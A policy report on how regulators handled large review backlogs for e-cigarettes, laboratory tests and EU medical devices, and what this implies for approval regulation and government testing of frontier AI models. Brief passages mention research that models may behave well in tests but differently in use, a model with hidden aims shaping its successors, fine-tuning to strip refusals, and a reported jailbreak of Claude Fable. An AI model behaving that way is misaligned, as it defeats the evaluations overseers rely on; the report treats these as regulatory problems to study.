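The totals are so large because the agency treated every combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size as a separate product. A company with 200 flavours, 10 strengths and 5 bottle sizes would have 10,000 products. FDA (2023) reported that one company's submission covered about 17 million products, and Zeller describes another group of applications from a single company that covered about 4.5 million. Together, these products made up four-fifths of the six-year total.

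By mid-January 2021 the agency had processed applications for 4.8 million products from just over 230 companies, according to FDA's *Perspective* (2021). A regulator that planned its staffing by the number of firms would have badly underestimated its workload.

### Why e-cigarette makers paid no fees

Tobacco companies pay user fees, but the law sets the total in advance and divides it among six classes of product, which include cigars and pipe tobacco but not e-cigarettes. The FDA has said the law gives it no way to calculate a fee for e-cigarettes, according to Vaping360's *House Dems Reject Proposed FDA User Fees for Vape Companies*. The agency repeatedly asked Congress to change this and to add $100 million to the total, which halfwheel's *Trump's Budget Calls for E-Cigarette User Fees, Likely Hikes for Cigars* puts at $712 million a year.

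At the drug program's average cost of $341,000 per staff-year, $712 million would pay for about 2,090 staff-years. If those staff had only reviewed the 8 million applications from fiscal 2020, they would have had about half an hour for each. But the money also had to pay for the FDA's other tobacco work, including enforcement.

Companies also had less reason to limit their applications because they paid no fee for each additional flavour. An application submitted by the deadline could keep an existing product on sale for a year. Even at $100 per product, the fees for submitting 17 million products would have totalled $1.7 billion.

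### Refusing applications without a full review

The FDA checks an application for a new tobacco product twice before scientific review, first deciding whether to accept it and then whether it is complete enough to file. The agency turned away the two largest submissions, which covered roughly 21.5 million products, at these stages because they lacked a required environmental assessment or had an inadequate one. It did so without having to judge whether any of the products was good for public health.

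Many of the remaining applications passed both checks, so the agency devised another shortcut, described in FDA's internal memorandum *ENDS Containing Non-Tobacco Flavored E-Liquid* (July 2021). The acting commissioner had asked the tobacco center's scientists to decide as many applications as possible by September 10, when the year of protection ended. For flavoured products, the scientists wanted evidence that the product helped adult smokers more than the company's own tobacco-flavoured product did. They expected this evidence to come from a randomized trial or a study that followed the same users over time.

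Under the plan, a reviewer checked only whether an application contained such a study, not the study's quality. An application without one had a "fatal flaw", and the agency would probably refuse it. The center started with the twelve manufacturers that had the most applications waiting, which together accounted for 85 percent of the backlog.

The center had planned to send the other companies letters asking where the studies were in their applications. It dropped the letters less than three weeks later to save work on both sides, according to FDA's *Addendum to Approach to PMTAs for Non-Tobacco Flavored ENDS* (2021). Instead, it applied the same check to a ranked list of more than 150 companies. The FDA later added a note to both memoranda saying that the term "fatal flaw review" oversimplified its process.

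By September 8, 2021, the FDA had issued 132 denial orders covering more than 946,000 flavoured products, an average of about 7,200 per order. It had acted on about 93 percent of the applications submitted by the deadline. By March 2023 it had made decisions on more than 99 percent of nearly 26 million products and had authorized 23.

This was a sensible way to handle applications with almost no evidence, since the law puts the burden of proof on the company. Checking for a study could not by itself get a bad product approved, because a product that passed still needed a full review. But it could reject a good product whose maker had used another kind of evidence. Zeller wrote that the agency would consider other evidence if it was robust, though a reviewer looking only for two types of study might miss it.

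### The shortcut in court

Rejected companies sued. In one case, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit accused the FDA of telling two companies what evidence to provide and then demanding something else, which it called a "regulatory switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling on April 2, 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). The justices held that the agency had not unlawfully changed its position on the evidence it required.

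The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA's mistake in not considering the companies' marketing plans mattered. The Fifth Circuit had used the wrong legal test for that question, so the justices sent it back. They also did not decide whether the FDA should have proposed its evidence standard publicly and invited comments before applying it.

Two appeals courts gave opposite answers to that last question in August 2026. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency didn't need notice-and-comment rulemaking to adopt the standard. Nine days later, the Fifth Circuit held that it did, and cancelled a set of denials, in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). According to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), the court reasoned that the standard applied to anyone who might seek approval for a flavoured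 product, that internal memoranda suggested staff could not depart from it, and that the agency had developed it as a general policy rather than while judging a particular application.

The dispute shows a difficulty with mass screening. A regulator with thousands of similar applications needs one test that staff can apply quickly and consistently, but the more uniform the test, the more it looks like a rule that needs public consultation first. Consulting on the test before the applications arrive would be safer. NicQuid applied in 2020, was refused in 2024 and won a chance in 2026 to have the FDA reconsider, so the shortcut did not save much time for that company.

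### Products still on sale

The FDA has received more than 27 million applications and authorized only 45 e-cigarettes, according to Bloomberg Government's *E-Cigarette Makers Object to How FDA Will Review Flavored Vapes*. The latest authorizations included the first fruit flavours, mango and blueberry. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported that an FDA memorandum made public in June 2026 raised doubts about that decision, because fruit-flavoured products had done no significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones. The decision is hard to reconcile with the test the agency had used to refuse so many other flavours.

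Refusing an application doesn't take the product off the shelves. In 2021 Zeller admitted that the FDA could not, in practice, act against every illegal tobacco product. Since January of that year, the FDA had sent warning letters to 170 firms that had listed more than 17 million e-cigarette products but had not applied for approval by the deadline. It later sought fines from more than 60 manufacturers and more than 100 retailers, and joined a customs operation that seized over $18 million worth of imports.

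On May 8, 2026, the agency went further and said it generally would not prioritize action against certain unapproved e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches. Among other conditions, the company must have an application that the FDA has accepted and filed, or a pending request to change an authorized product. The FDA still describes all unauthorized new tobacco products as illegal, but some companies can in effect start selling once their application passes the completeness checks, before scientists have finished reviewing the evidence.

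Some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the new policy only the night before, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Health groups, pediatricians and parents sued to overturn it in July (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA Over Policy*, 2026). A maker of flavoured liquids has asked to defend the policy in court, saying its products could otherwise disappear from shops (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*).

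Larger companies object to the approval system itself. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds argue that the FDA delays their products for years past the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products sell in large numbers, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. If they are right, the backlog puts companies that obey the premarket approval rules at a disadvantage to competitors that ignore them.

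### Laboratory tests: a backlog that never arrived

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, often in a hospital. The FDA long held that these tests were medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce its device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end this exception in five stages over four years. Nearly every laboratory with its own tests would have had to follow the rules for device manufacturers, according to Health Law Advisor's *A Final Rule Bites the Dust, Part II* (2025).

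The FDA estimated that the rule would affect nearly 80,000 existing tests from almost 1,200 laboratories, and about 10,000 new tests a year. The average 510(k) takes 104 hours of staff time. At that rate, reviewing the existing tests would have taken

80,000 × 104 = 8.3 million hours,

or about 4,000 staff-years, nearly twice the yearly staff time of the entire device program. If half of the new tests also needed a 510(k), they would have added about 520,000 hours a year, more than the FDA spends on all its current 510(k)s.

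The agency planned to avoid most of this work. It generally did not intend to require premarket review for tests already on sale, unless a laboratory changed them significantly. The first stages covered reports of harm, registration and manufacturing quality. Review of new high-risk tests would start in November 2027, and of moderate-risk tests in May 2028. By then a new five-year fee agreement would be in effect, and laboratories would have had a chance to help negotiate it.

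This plan was more careful than the one for e-cigarettes, because it spread out the work and gave the agency time to arrange funding. It also let old tests stay in use for years without the evidence that new ones needed. A laboratory might therefore keep an outdated test because replacing it would require a review.

We don't know whether the plan would have worked, because a federal judge in Texas cancelled the whole rule on March 31, 2025, about five weeks before the first stage (Gonzalez, 2025, *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*). Gonzalez writes on the blog of the law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs. The judge held that Congress had not given the FDA authority over laboratory-developed test services. The government did not appeal, and the FDA later restored the old wording of its regulations.

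As of 2026, laboratories therefore remain under a separate federal law on laboratory quality, and the FDA does not review most of these tests before use. The case is good evidence that the agency expected more work than it could review at once, but the rule failed because the FDA lacked legal authority, not because it had too few reviewers.

### European devices: too few certifiers

In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies do much of the work that the FDA does for devices in the United States. National authorities appoint them and check their competence. A manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, and needs its certificate to sell any device above the lowest risk level. Tens of thousands of companies sell more than 500,000 types of device on the European market, though many are low-risk products that need no certificate.

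The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, partly because the French company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The rules, which applied from May 2021, demanded more clinical evidence and required new certificates even for devices already on sale. The notified bodies also had to qualify again, which reduced the number of organizations allowed to do the work just as the work increased.

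By January 2023 only 36 notified bodies had qualified. They reported that they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. About 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then.

That pace works out at roughly 5,000 certificates in 19 months, or 3,200 a year. If each old certificate needed one replacement, the other 14,400 would have taken another four and a half years, until late 2028. (Companies can drop a product or combine certificates, so this is only a rough estimate.)

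In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 to meet the stricter rules for most high-risk devices, and until the end of 2028 for others, provided they applied to a notified body and signed a contract with it in 2024. Hospitals could keep buying familiar devices, but patients had to wait longer for the stricter checks the law required. The EU also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests, after new rules raised the share that needed a notified body's review from about 8 percent to about 80 percent.

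The number of notified bodies has since risen to about 50, but many devices are still sold under old certificates in 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that certificates no longer expire automatically after five years. Notified bodies would instead review them periodically according to risk. This would free some of the time they spend on renewals, but it would also mean fewer complete re-examinations.

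Europe's experience suggests that fees alone can't prevent a backlog. Manufacturers paid for the reviews, and certifiers could hire staff without waiting for a legislature to approve a budget. But the certifiers still needed people who understood both the devices and the new rules, and governments needed time to check each certifier. Private evaluators for AI could face the same shortage of qualified people.

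### What makes drugs different

| | New drugs | E-cigarettes | Laboratory tests | European devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of creating another product | Very high | Very low for a new flavour or strength | Often modest | Varies widely |
| Variants | Few | Up to millions per company | Many tests per laboratory | Many models and sizes |
| Who pays for review | Sponsors | Makers of other tobacco products | Laboratories, under the cancelled plan | Manufacturers |
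| Existing products when the rule began | Almost no backlog today | Already on sale, needed approval | Already in use, mostly exempt from review | Already on sale, needed new certificates |

The number of new applications probably depends most on how much it costs to create a product. Drug sponsors drop most weak products during years of trials, before applying, whereas an e-cigarette company could create a new product by changing a recipe. Requiring serious evidence can restore some of that cost, but only if companies know the regulator will enforce the requirement. Many e-cigarette makers submitted applications without the studies the FDA wanted, and the agency had earlier suggested that new long-term studies would probably not be necessary.

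The number of variants depends partly on how the regulator defines a product. The FDA could have reviewed liquids together when the differences between them didn't affect the risk, and separately when they did. A company could hide an important change in a group of similar products, but treating two bottle sizes as two products uses up reviewers' time without making anyone much safer.

How an agency is funded determines whether it can add reviewers as applications increase. The FDA's tobacco center collected the same fees however many e-cigarette applications it received. Drug and device fees can adjust to the workload, but only slowly. Even with more money, qualified reviewers may not be available immediately, as happened in Europe.

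Existing products can overwhelm even a regulator that could easily handle the new ones. Suppose *S* products are waiting when a rule begins, *A* new ones arrive each year, and reviewers can handle *C* a year. If *C* is larger than *A*, the backlog lasts

*S* / (*C* − *A*) years.

A backlog of 80,000 products takes 20 years to clear if 10,000 new ones arrive each year and reviewers can handle 14,000, because only 4,000 reviews a year go to the backlog. Doubling capacity to 28,000 cuts this to about four and a half years, because all of the added capacity goes to the backlog. If capacity is below 10,000, the backlog never clears.

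The FDA once had this problem with drugs too. When Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, the agency had to re-examine more than 3,000 products it had approved since 1938 for safety alone. It brought in panels from the National Academy of Sciences, but more than 20 years later it still had not finished. Most of those drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. Today's drug reviewers have a manageable workload partly because their predecessors spent decades working through the old products.

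## What an AI developer would submit for approval

A drug sponsor applies to sell a particular molecule at stated doses for stated uses. It is less obvious what an AI developer would be asking a regulator to approve, because the developer and many of its customers can change the model at any time.

Carpenter and Ezell list five conditions that help approval regulation work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, identify the firms, measure the risk with tests, observe the testing, and notice if somebody develops a product in secret. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but think it could with better policy or changes in the industry.

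### An identifiable product

Drug law helps create the thing it regulates, through categories such as the investigational new drug. Batches of a drug are nearly identical, so results from thousands of patients can be combined as evidence about one product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an AI regulator would want to combine test results and incident reports in the same way, but would first have to know which models each finding applies to.

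The core of an AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. Legislators have often tried to identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, with 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even this is hard to measure. A legislature would have to decide whether to count repeated work twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from a saved copy, and whether to count the computing power used when one model writes training data for another. Whatever it decided, developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

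A law could instead cover models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. The FDA avoids this problem because a new drug needs approval whether or not anyone suspects it of being dangerous.

### Six hard cases

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a manufacturer must generally make a new submission if a change to a device affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A similar rule for AI models might give these answers.

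| Change | New application? | Who would file it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned copy | Only if it goes beyond limits already approved | The developer if it hosts the copy, otherwise the customer |
| A new tool or agent framework | Only if the system can do much more than the versions tested | The company offering the combined system |
| More computing power at use | Yes, above an approved limit | The developer |
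| A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | Yes, perhaps a shorter one | Whoever trains the smaller model |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, even if the same model is already available online | The developer, before release |
| Use inside the developer | At least advance notice | The developer |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might do this to teach a model its house style, and a criminal might do it to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. Requiring an application for every fine-tuned copy would repeat the FDA's trouble with e-cigarette flavours, because new versions are cheap to make. A developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers could instead test how dangerous a copy a determined customer could produce, then seek approval for the whole service.

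An agent framework is software that lets a model use tools, such as a web browser, and work through a long task. A framework can change the risk even if the model's weights stay the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel and none would need approval on its own. The company that builds such a system knows how it fits together, but Carpenter and Ezell note that companies using someone else's model may lack the money, expertise and confidential information to test it properly. The model's developer would therefore have to do much of the testing with the best frameworks available, and the regulator would need to leave a safety margin in case better ones appear.

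Developers can also get better answers from the same model by giving it more computing power to reason before it replies. The regulator could limit that computing power, like the maximum dose on a drug label. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could keep to the limit, but nobody could enforce it on people running their own copies.

A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs has its own weights, so it counts as a new product under almost any definition. The regulator might still miss it if approval depended on the computing power used in training, just as California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini. If one company makes both models, the regulator could compare them, as the FDA does with 510(k) devices. The smaller model would still need its own safety tests, because it could have similar abilities without the larger one's safeguards.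 A rival could also train a model on answers collected from a public service without the original developer knowing.

Releasing weights for download is different because nobody can recall them. The FDA can take a dangerous drug off the market, but people who have copied a model can keep it, alter it and pass it on. They can also ignore any limits on fine-tuning, tools or computing power. The regulator would have to judge the most dangerous system that users could make from the weights, which is much harder than judging the model as released. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on making models harder to modify, but consider it an open question how much this would help.

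A rule tied to sale would miss a model that its developer uses only internally. That gap matters less for drugs, since a failed compound on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. But an unreleased model can do harm, as Bennett warns. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two examples: a developer could use a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and a model with dangerous hidden aims could help build its successors.

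The investigational new drug application (IND), which a drug company must file at least 30 days before starting human trials, is a partial precedent. An AI developer could likewise give 30 days' notice before using a new model internally. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, which would involve the regulator before the model exists.

### Approving future changes in advance

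The FDA already deals with a smaller version of this problem through the plans for future device changes that Congress authorized in 2022. Each plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing the changes, including pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

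Suppose a company sells a program that finds tumours on scans and wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its plan requires the new version to find at least 90 percent of the tumours in a set of scans kept out of training. If the retrained program meets this requirement and the plan's other conditions, the company can release it without a new submission, as long as it keeps records. If the program falls short, the company can't use the plan to release it. The company will probably need a new submission if it wants the program to look for tumours in a different organ, which the plan doesn't mention.

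A company that departs from its plan and sells the changed device generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek to seize the devices or stop their sale. Changing the plan usually requires another submission.

The statute, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, has two further safeguards. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it. And when another company uses the device as the comparison for a 510(k), it must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. This makes it harder for small losses of quality to build up from one device to the next.

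Change plans would probably suit routine updates to a frontier model, such as fixing a security weakness. They wouldn't cover a new training method that unexpectedly made the model much better at breaking into computers, because the developer couldn't have described that change beforehand. This limit is reasonable, since a regulator would most want to examine unexpected gains in ability.

The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care*, which argues for lighter FDA regulation, supports change plans. It objects that ordinary review can take up to a year, while developers release new models every few months.

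### When the supplier changes the model

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is harder to fit into this system. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any medical device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency acknowledges there may be too many possible inputs and outputs for its usual software testing methods to be practical.

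The FDA is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two steps. The manufacturer would first run standard tests of whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour, does its medical task well and keeps doing so in varied conditions. Devices that act as agents would face extra tests. The manufacturer would then check the device in realistic use, and riskier devices would need more evidence. One method is to run the device alongside doctors without letting it affect any patient's care.

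The agency would test the finished device, as doctors or patients would use it, instead of the underlying model alone. But many manufacturers will build on another company's model, which that company may update without asking them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering responses ranging from having the manufacturer record the change in its own files to requiring FDA authorization before the change is put into use. The agency is also asking how manufacturers could detect such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

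The device manufacturer would remain the sponsor. The model's developer could choose to give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which many manufacturers could cite in their own submissions. But filing it would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials (2026)).

This division of responsibility makes sense for medical mistakes, which depend heavily on the finished device and who uses it. It makes less sense for the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Every product built on the model might carry that risk, and most of the companies selling those products could not measure or remove it. For such risks, the model's developer would have to be the sponsor.

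The FDA's powers also depend on what a company intends its product to do. The Cato Institute points out that general-purpose chatbots therefore fall outside the FDA's device rules, although millions of people ask them health questions. A regulator for frontier models could not rely on intended use, because developers don't intend most of the dangerous uses.

The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set pass marks for a product whose answers vary. Lenz also notes that current rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift even when its design stays the same.

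The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Lenz, the device center has said before that it might accept this trade, but has been reluctant to do so. The late and missing follow-up studies for drugs are a good reason for its reluctance. If an AI developer could release a model on the promise of later monitoring, the regulator would need a way to enforce that promise, such as permission that expires unless the results arrive.

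### Identifiable firms

Drug companies have strong reasons to make themselves known. Developing a drug is expensive, and a company has to claim a patent to keep competitors from copying it. Regulation also leads companies to set up departments that keep records and deal with the agency, which makes these companies easier to observe.

The few developers that train frontier AI models from scratch are well known too, so a regulator could find them. Carpenter and Ezell note that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made staff responsible for documenting how they assess catastrophic risks. The condition is harder to meet further down the supply chain, where a regulator would struggle to find everyone who adapts models or builds products on them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that if every company that builds AI for its own use is part of the market, then Walmart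 is an AI company.

### Tests that measure the risk

Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug regulators know many of the ways in which a drug can hurt people, such as damage to the liver, and can estimate how often each occurs. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial with 3,000 patients includes at least one case is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95 percent.

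This calculation is useful because the patients in a trial roughly resemble those who will take the drug. An AI developer could collect a million harmless answers to ordinary questions and still learn little about misuse, because attackers search for the rare questions that produce harmful answers.

Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with a frontier model, either. Developers often use "red teaming", in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but they mostly look for problems they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite research suggesting that a model might behave well during tests but differently in use.

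In response to the objection that nobody can yet measure these risks, the AI Now Institute argues that drugs were once poorly understood too, and that scientists learned how they worked partly because companies had to produce evidence before selling them. The institute credits this argument to Amy Kapczynski, who advised its project. On this view, regulators shouldn't wait for good tests, because developers have little reason to pay for them until a regulator requires the results.

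Carpenter and Ezell's history supports part of this. Approval regulation took most of a century to develop. The FDA's demands encouraged better testing, but the agency also relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics, and on cancer researchers who helped develop phased trials. Requiring evidence can make developers pay for research, but it can't guarantee that anyone will find a reliable test for a particular danger. The worst harm might also come before the tests have matured, and society might not recover.

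The AI Now Institute itself thinks that FDA-style review fits finished applications best, and that listing a general-purpose model's possible harms in advance may be intractable. It suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide for the models themselves. Its reply is therefore weakest for frontier models, the models that most approval proposals would cover.

A regulator could still find some use for imperfect tests. In some areas of medicine, the FDA approves most or all new drugs based on an indirect measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could similarly test whether a model can carry out the main steps of a cyberattack. Researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent check for a catastrophe. A model that can't carry out these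 steps may therefore still be dangerous. But if it can, the regulator has strong evidence of a problem, which may be enough to refuse approval or demand better safeguards.

### Testing and development that outsiders can see

A drug sponsor would struggle to test a drug on thousands of people in secret, because it needs an investigational new drug application (IND) and the trial involves hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians. An AI developer, however, can run thousands of tests on its own computers and report only the favourable results. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers are often reluctant to share information and may not record all their internal tests.

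A regulator could require developers to register important tests before running them, or it could test the models itself. Independent checks would require staff with access to the models. Carpenter and Ezell mention that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. That is nearly 12 times the staff of the FDA's whole drug program. An AI regulator overseeing only a few companies would need far fewer people.

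Selling a secret drug is also difficult, because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers usually have to agree to pay. AI has no similar group of professionals who would refuse an unapproved product. But training a frontier model from scratch takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it. They would be much less likely to notice the fine-tuning of a model or the training of a small one.

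Foreign development is even harder to control because people can download a model from anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that shared rules across countries would matter far more for AI than they do for drugs.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating mainly the company rather than the model. In their example, the law would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced, general-purpose AI. The developer might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models, including unreleased ones. It would also report major decisions made between regular reports, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

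Regulating the company would handle several of the hard cases well, because the same company would answer for its fine-tuned copies, agent frameworks, smaller models and internal use. The law could also cover risks that no review of a single model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Poor security or a disloyal employee could also cause great harm, whatever a model's properties.

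Their contrast with drugs is less convincing. They argue that a company seldom makes a drug more dangerous once it is on the market, whereas a bank can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one. That is true of pills already made, but the safety of the next batch depends on how the company runs its factory, which is why the FDA oversees manufacturing as well as approving the drug.

Regulating the company also requires definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that nothing legally important would depend on whether a model was new, but a developer would still have to decide whether a change was likely to bring a "substantial capability gain", and the regulator might disagree. Lawyers could also dispute their sample definition of the research to be covered, which refers to abilities comparable to typical human cognition. They accept that measuring abilities and risks would remain difficult.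 The advantage of their approach is that the arguments would be about how dangerous a change is rather than what to call it.

A developer might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms.

The spending threshold has a more serious weakness. It is meant to exempt small companies, but if the cost projection in *Certified Safe* is right, by 2028 a company could build a model that matches the frontier models of 2024 for a thousandth of the proposed threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread this way and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, but they argue that the leading companies would still need regulation of their own.

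Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the companies they cover need permission to release a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, with possible requirements ranging from public disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants. A law could use the $1 billion threshold to select the developers and still require approval for each major release. If the law required only reports, a developer could disclose a dangerous ability and release the model anyway. Developers would also have much less incentive to test their models than if a regulator could veto a release.

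A combined system could cover both releases and internal use, but it would need staff for each developer all year, as bank supervision does. With five to ten US companies above the threshold, the regulator could probably afford the staff. But it would rely on a few firms for its fees, which the FDA does not have to do when it reviews drugs.

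## Government testing of AI models and proposals to make it binding

No US federal law yet requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, or to pay the government to test one. Federal officials test models by agreement with the companies. In 2026 the president set up a voluntary testing program, and the government forced one model off the market for weeks by other means. Politicians and AI companies also proposed laws that year to make testing compulsory.

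### The center that tests models

The main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the new division and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Developers have since worked with CAISI to evaluate models before release. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't stop the release of a model that does badly.

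CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Associated Press calls CAISI tiny but gives no headcount. At the FDA drug program's average cost of $341,000 per staff-year, $10 million would pay for about 29 people.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

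The center's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Critics fear the center might soften its findings to please the industry or the president. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most proposals for new laws use the old one.

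### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than CAISI. The process has three steps:

- Federal agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
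- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or permit for AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the government finds. The FDA also has 30 days to consider a new drug trial, but it can stop the trial.

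The process is voluntary and measures only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not be enough for a model to be covered. The order provides no new money for the testing.

An earlier draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both the draft and the final order ruled out licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray still saw the order as a significant change, and its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. In early August,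 the White House went over the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

### How the government stopped Claude Fable

The government then showed it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it had no practical way to enforce the ban, so it shut the models down for everyone.

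According to the Cato Institute's account of the case, another private company had reported a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. The government then justified the export controls with verbal evidence, and there was no report of an expert evaluation. After private talks, the White House lifted the controls. Fable returned after several weeks with new safeguards, which limit what it can do and send more requests to weaker models.

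Cato calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It considers the FDA's approval process deeply flawed and wrong for AI, but argues that this system is in some ways worse. The FDA has to make technical decisions about specific risks under powers that Congress has defined, and it has to give reasons, which companies and scientists can challenge. With Fable, nobody outside the talks knew what made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

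This is a strong argument for a published standard. Cato also claims that companies that refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but that claim has less support. Anthropic says it had cooperated, so its case doesn't show what happens to a company that refuses, though it does suggest that cooperating gives a developer little protection.

A formal process may also be too slow to help. NicQuid, the e-cigarette company that challenged the FDA's refusal of its products, waited about two years for a court to rule in its favour, while Fable was back within weeks. Developers often replace their models within months, so a right of appeal would be of little use to them unless the courts moved much faster.

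### What the main plans would require

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed plan for a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's plan line by line. Anthropic set out its plan in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic later showed members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October.

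| Plan | What triggers review | Who tests | Time limit | Who can block release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Advanced cyber abilities, if the developer volunteers | Federal government | Up to 30 days | Nobody | Taxpayers |
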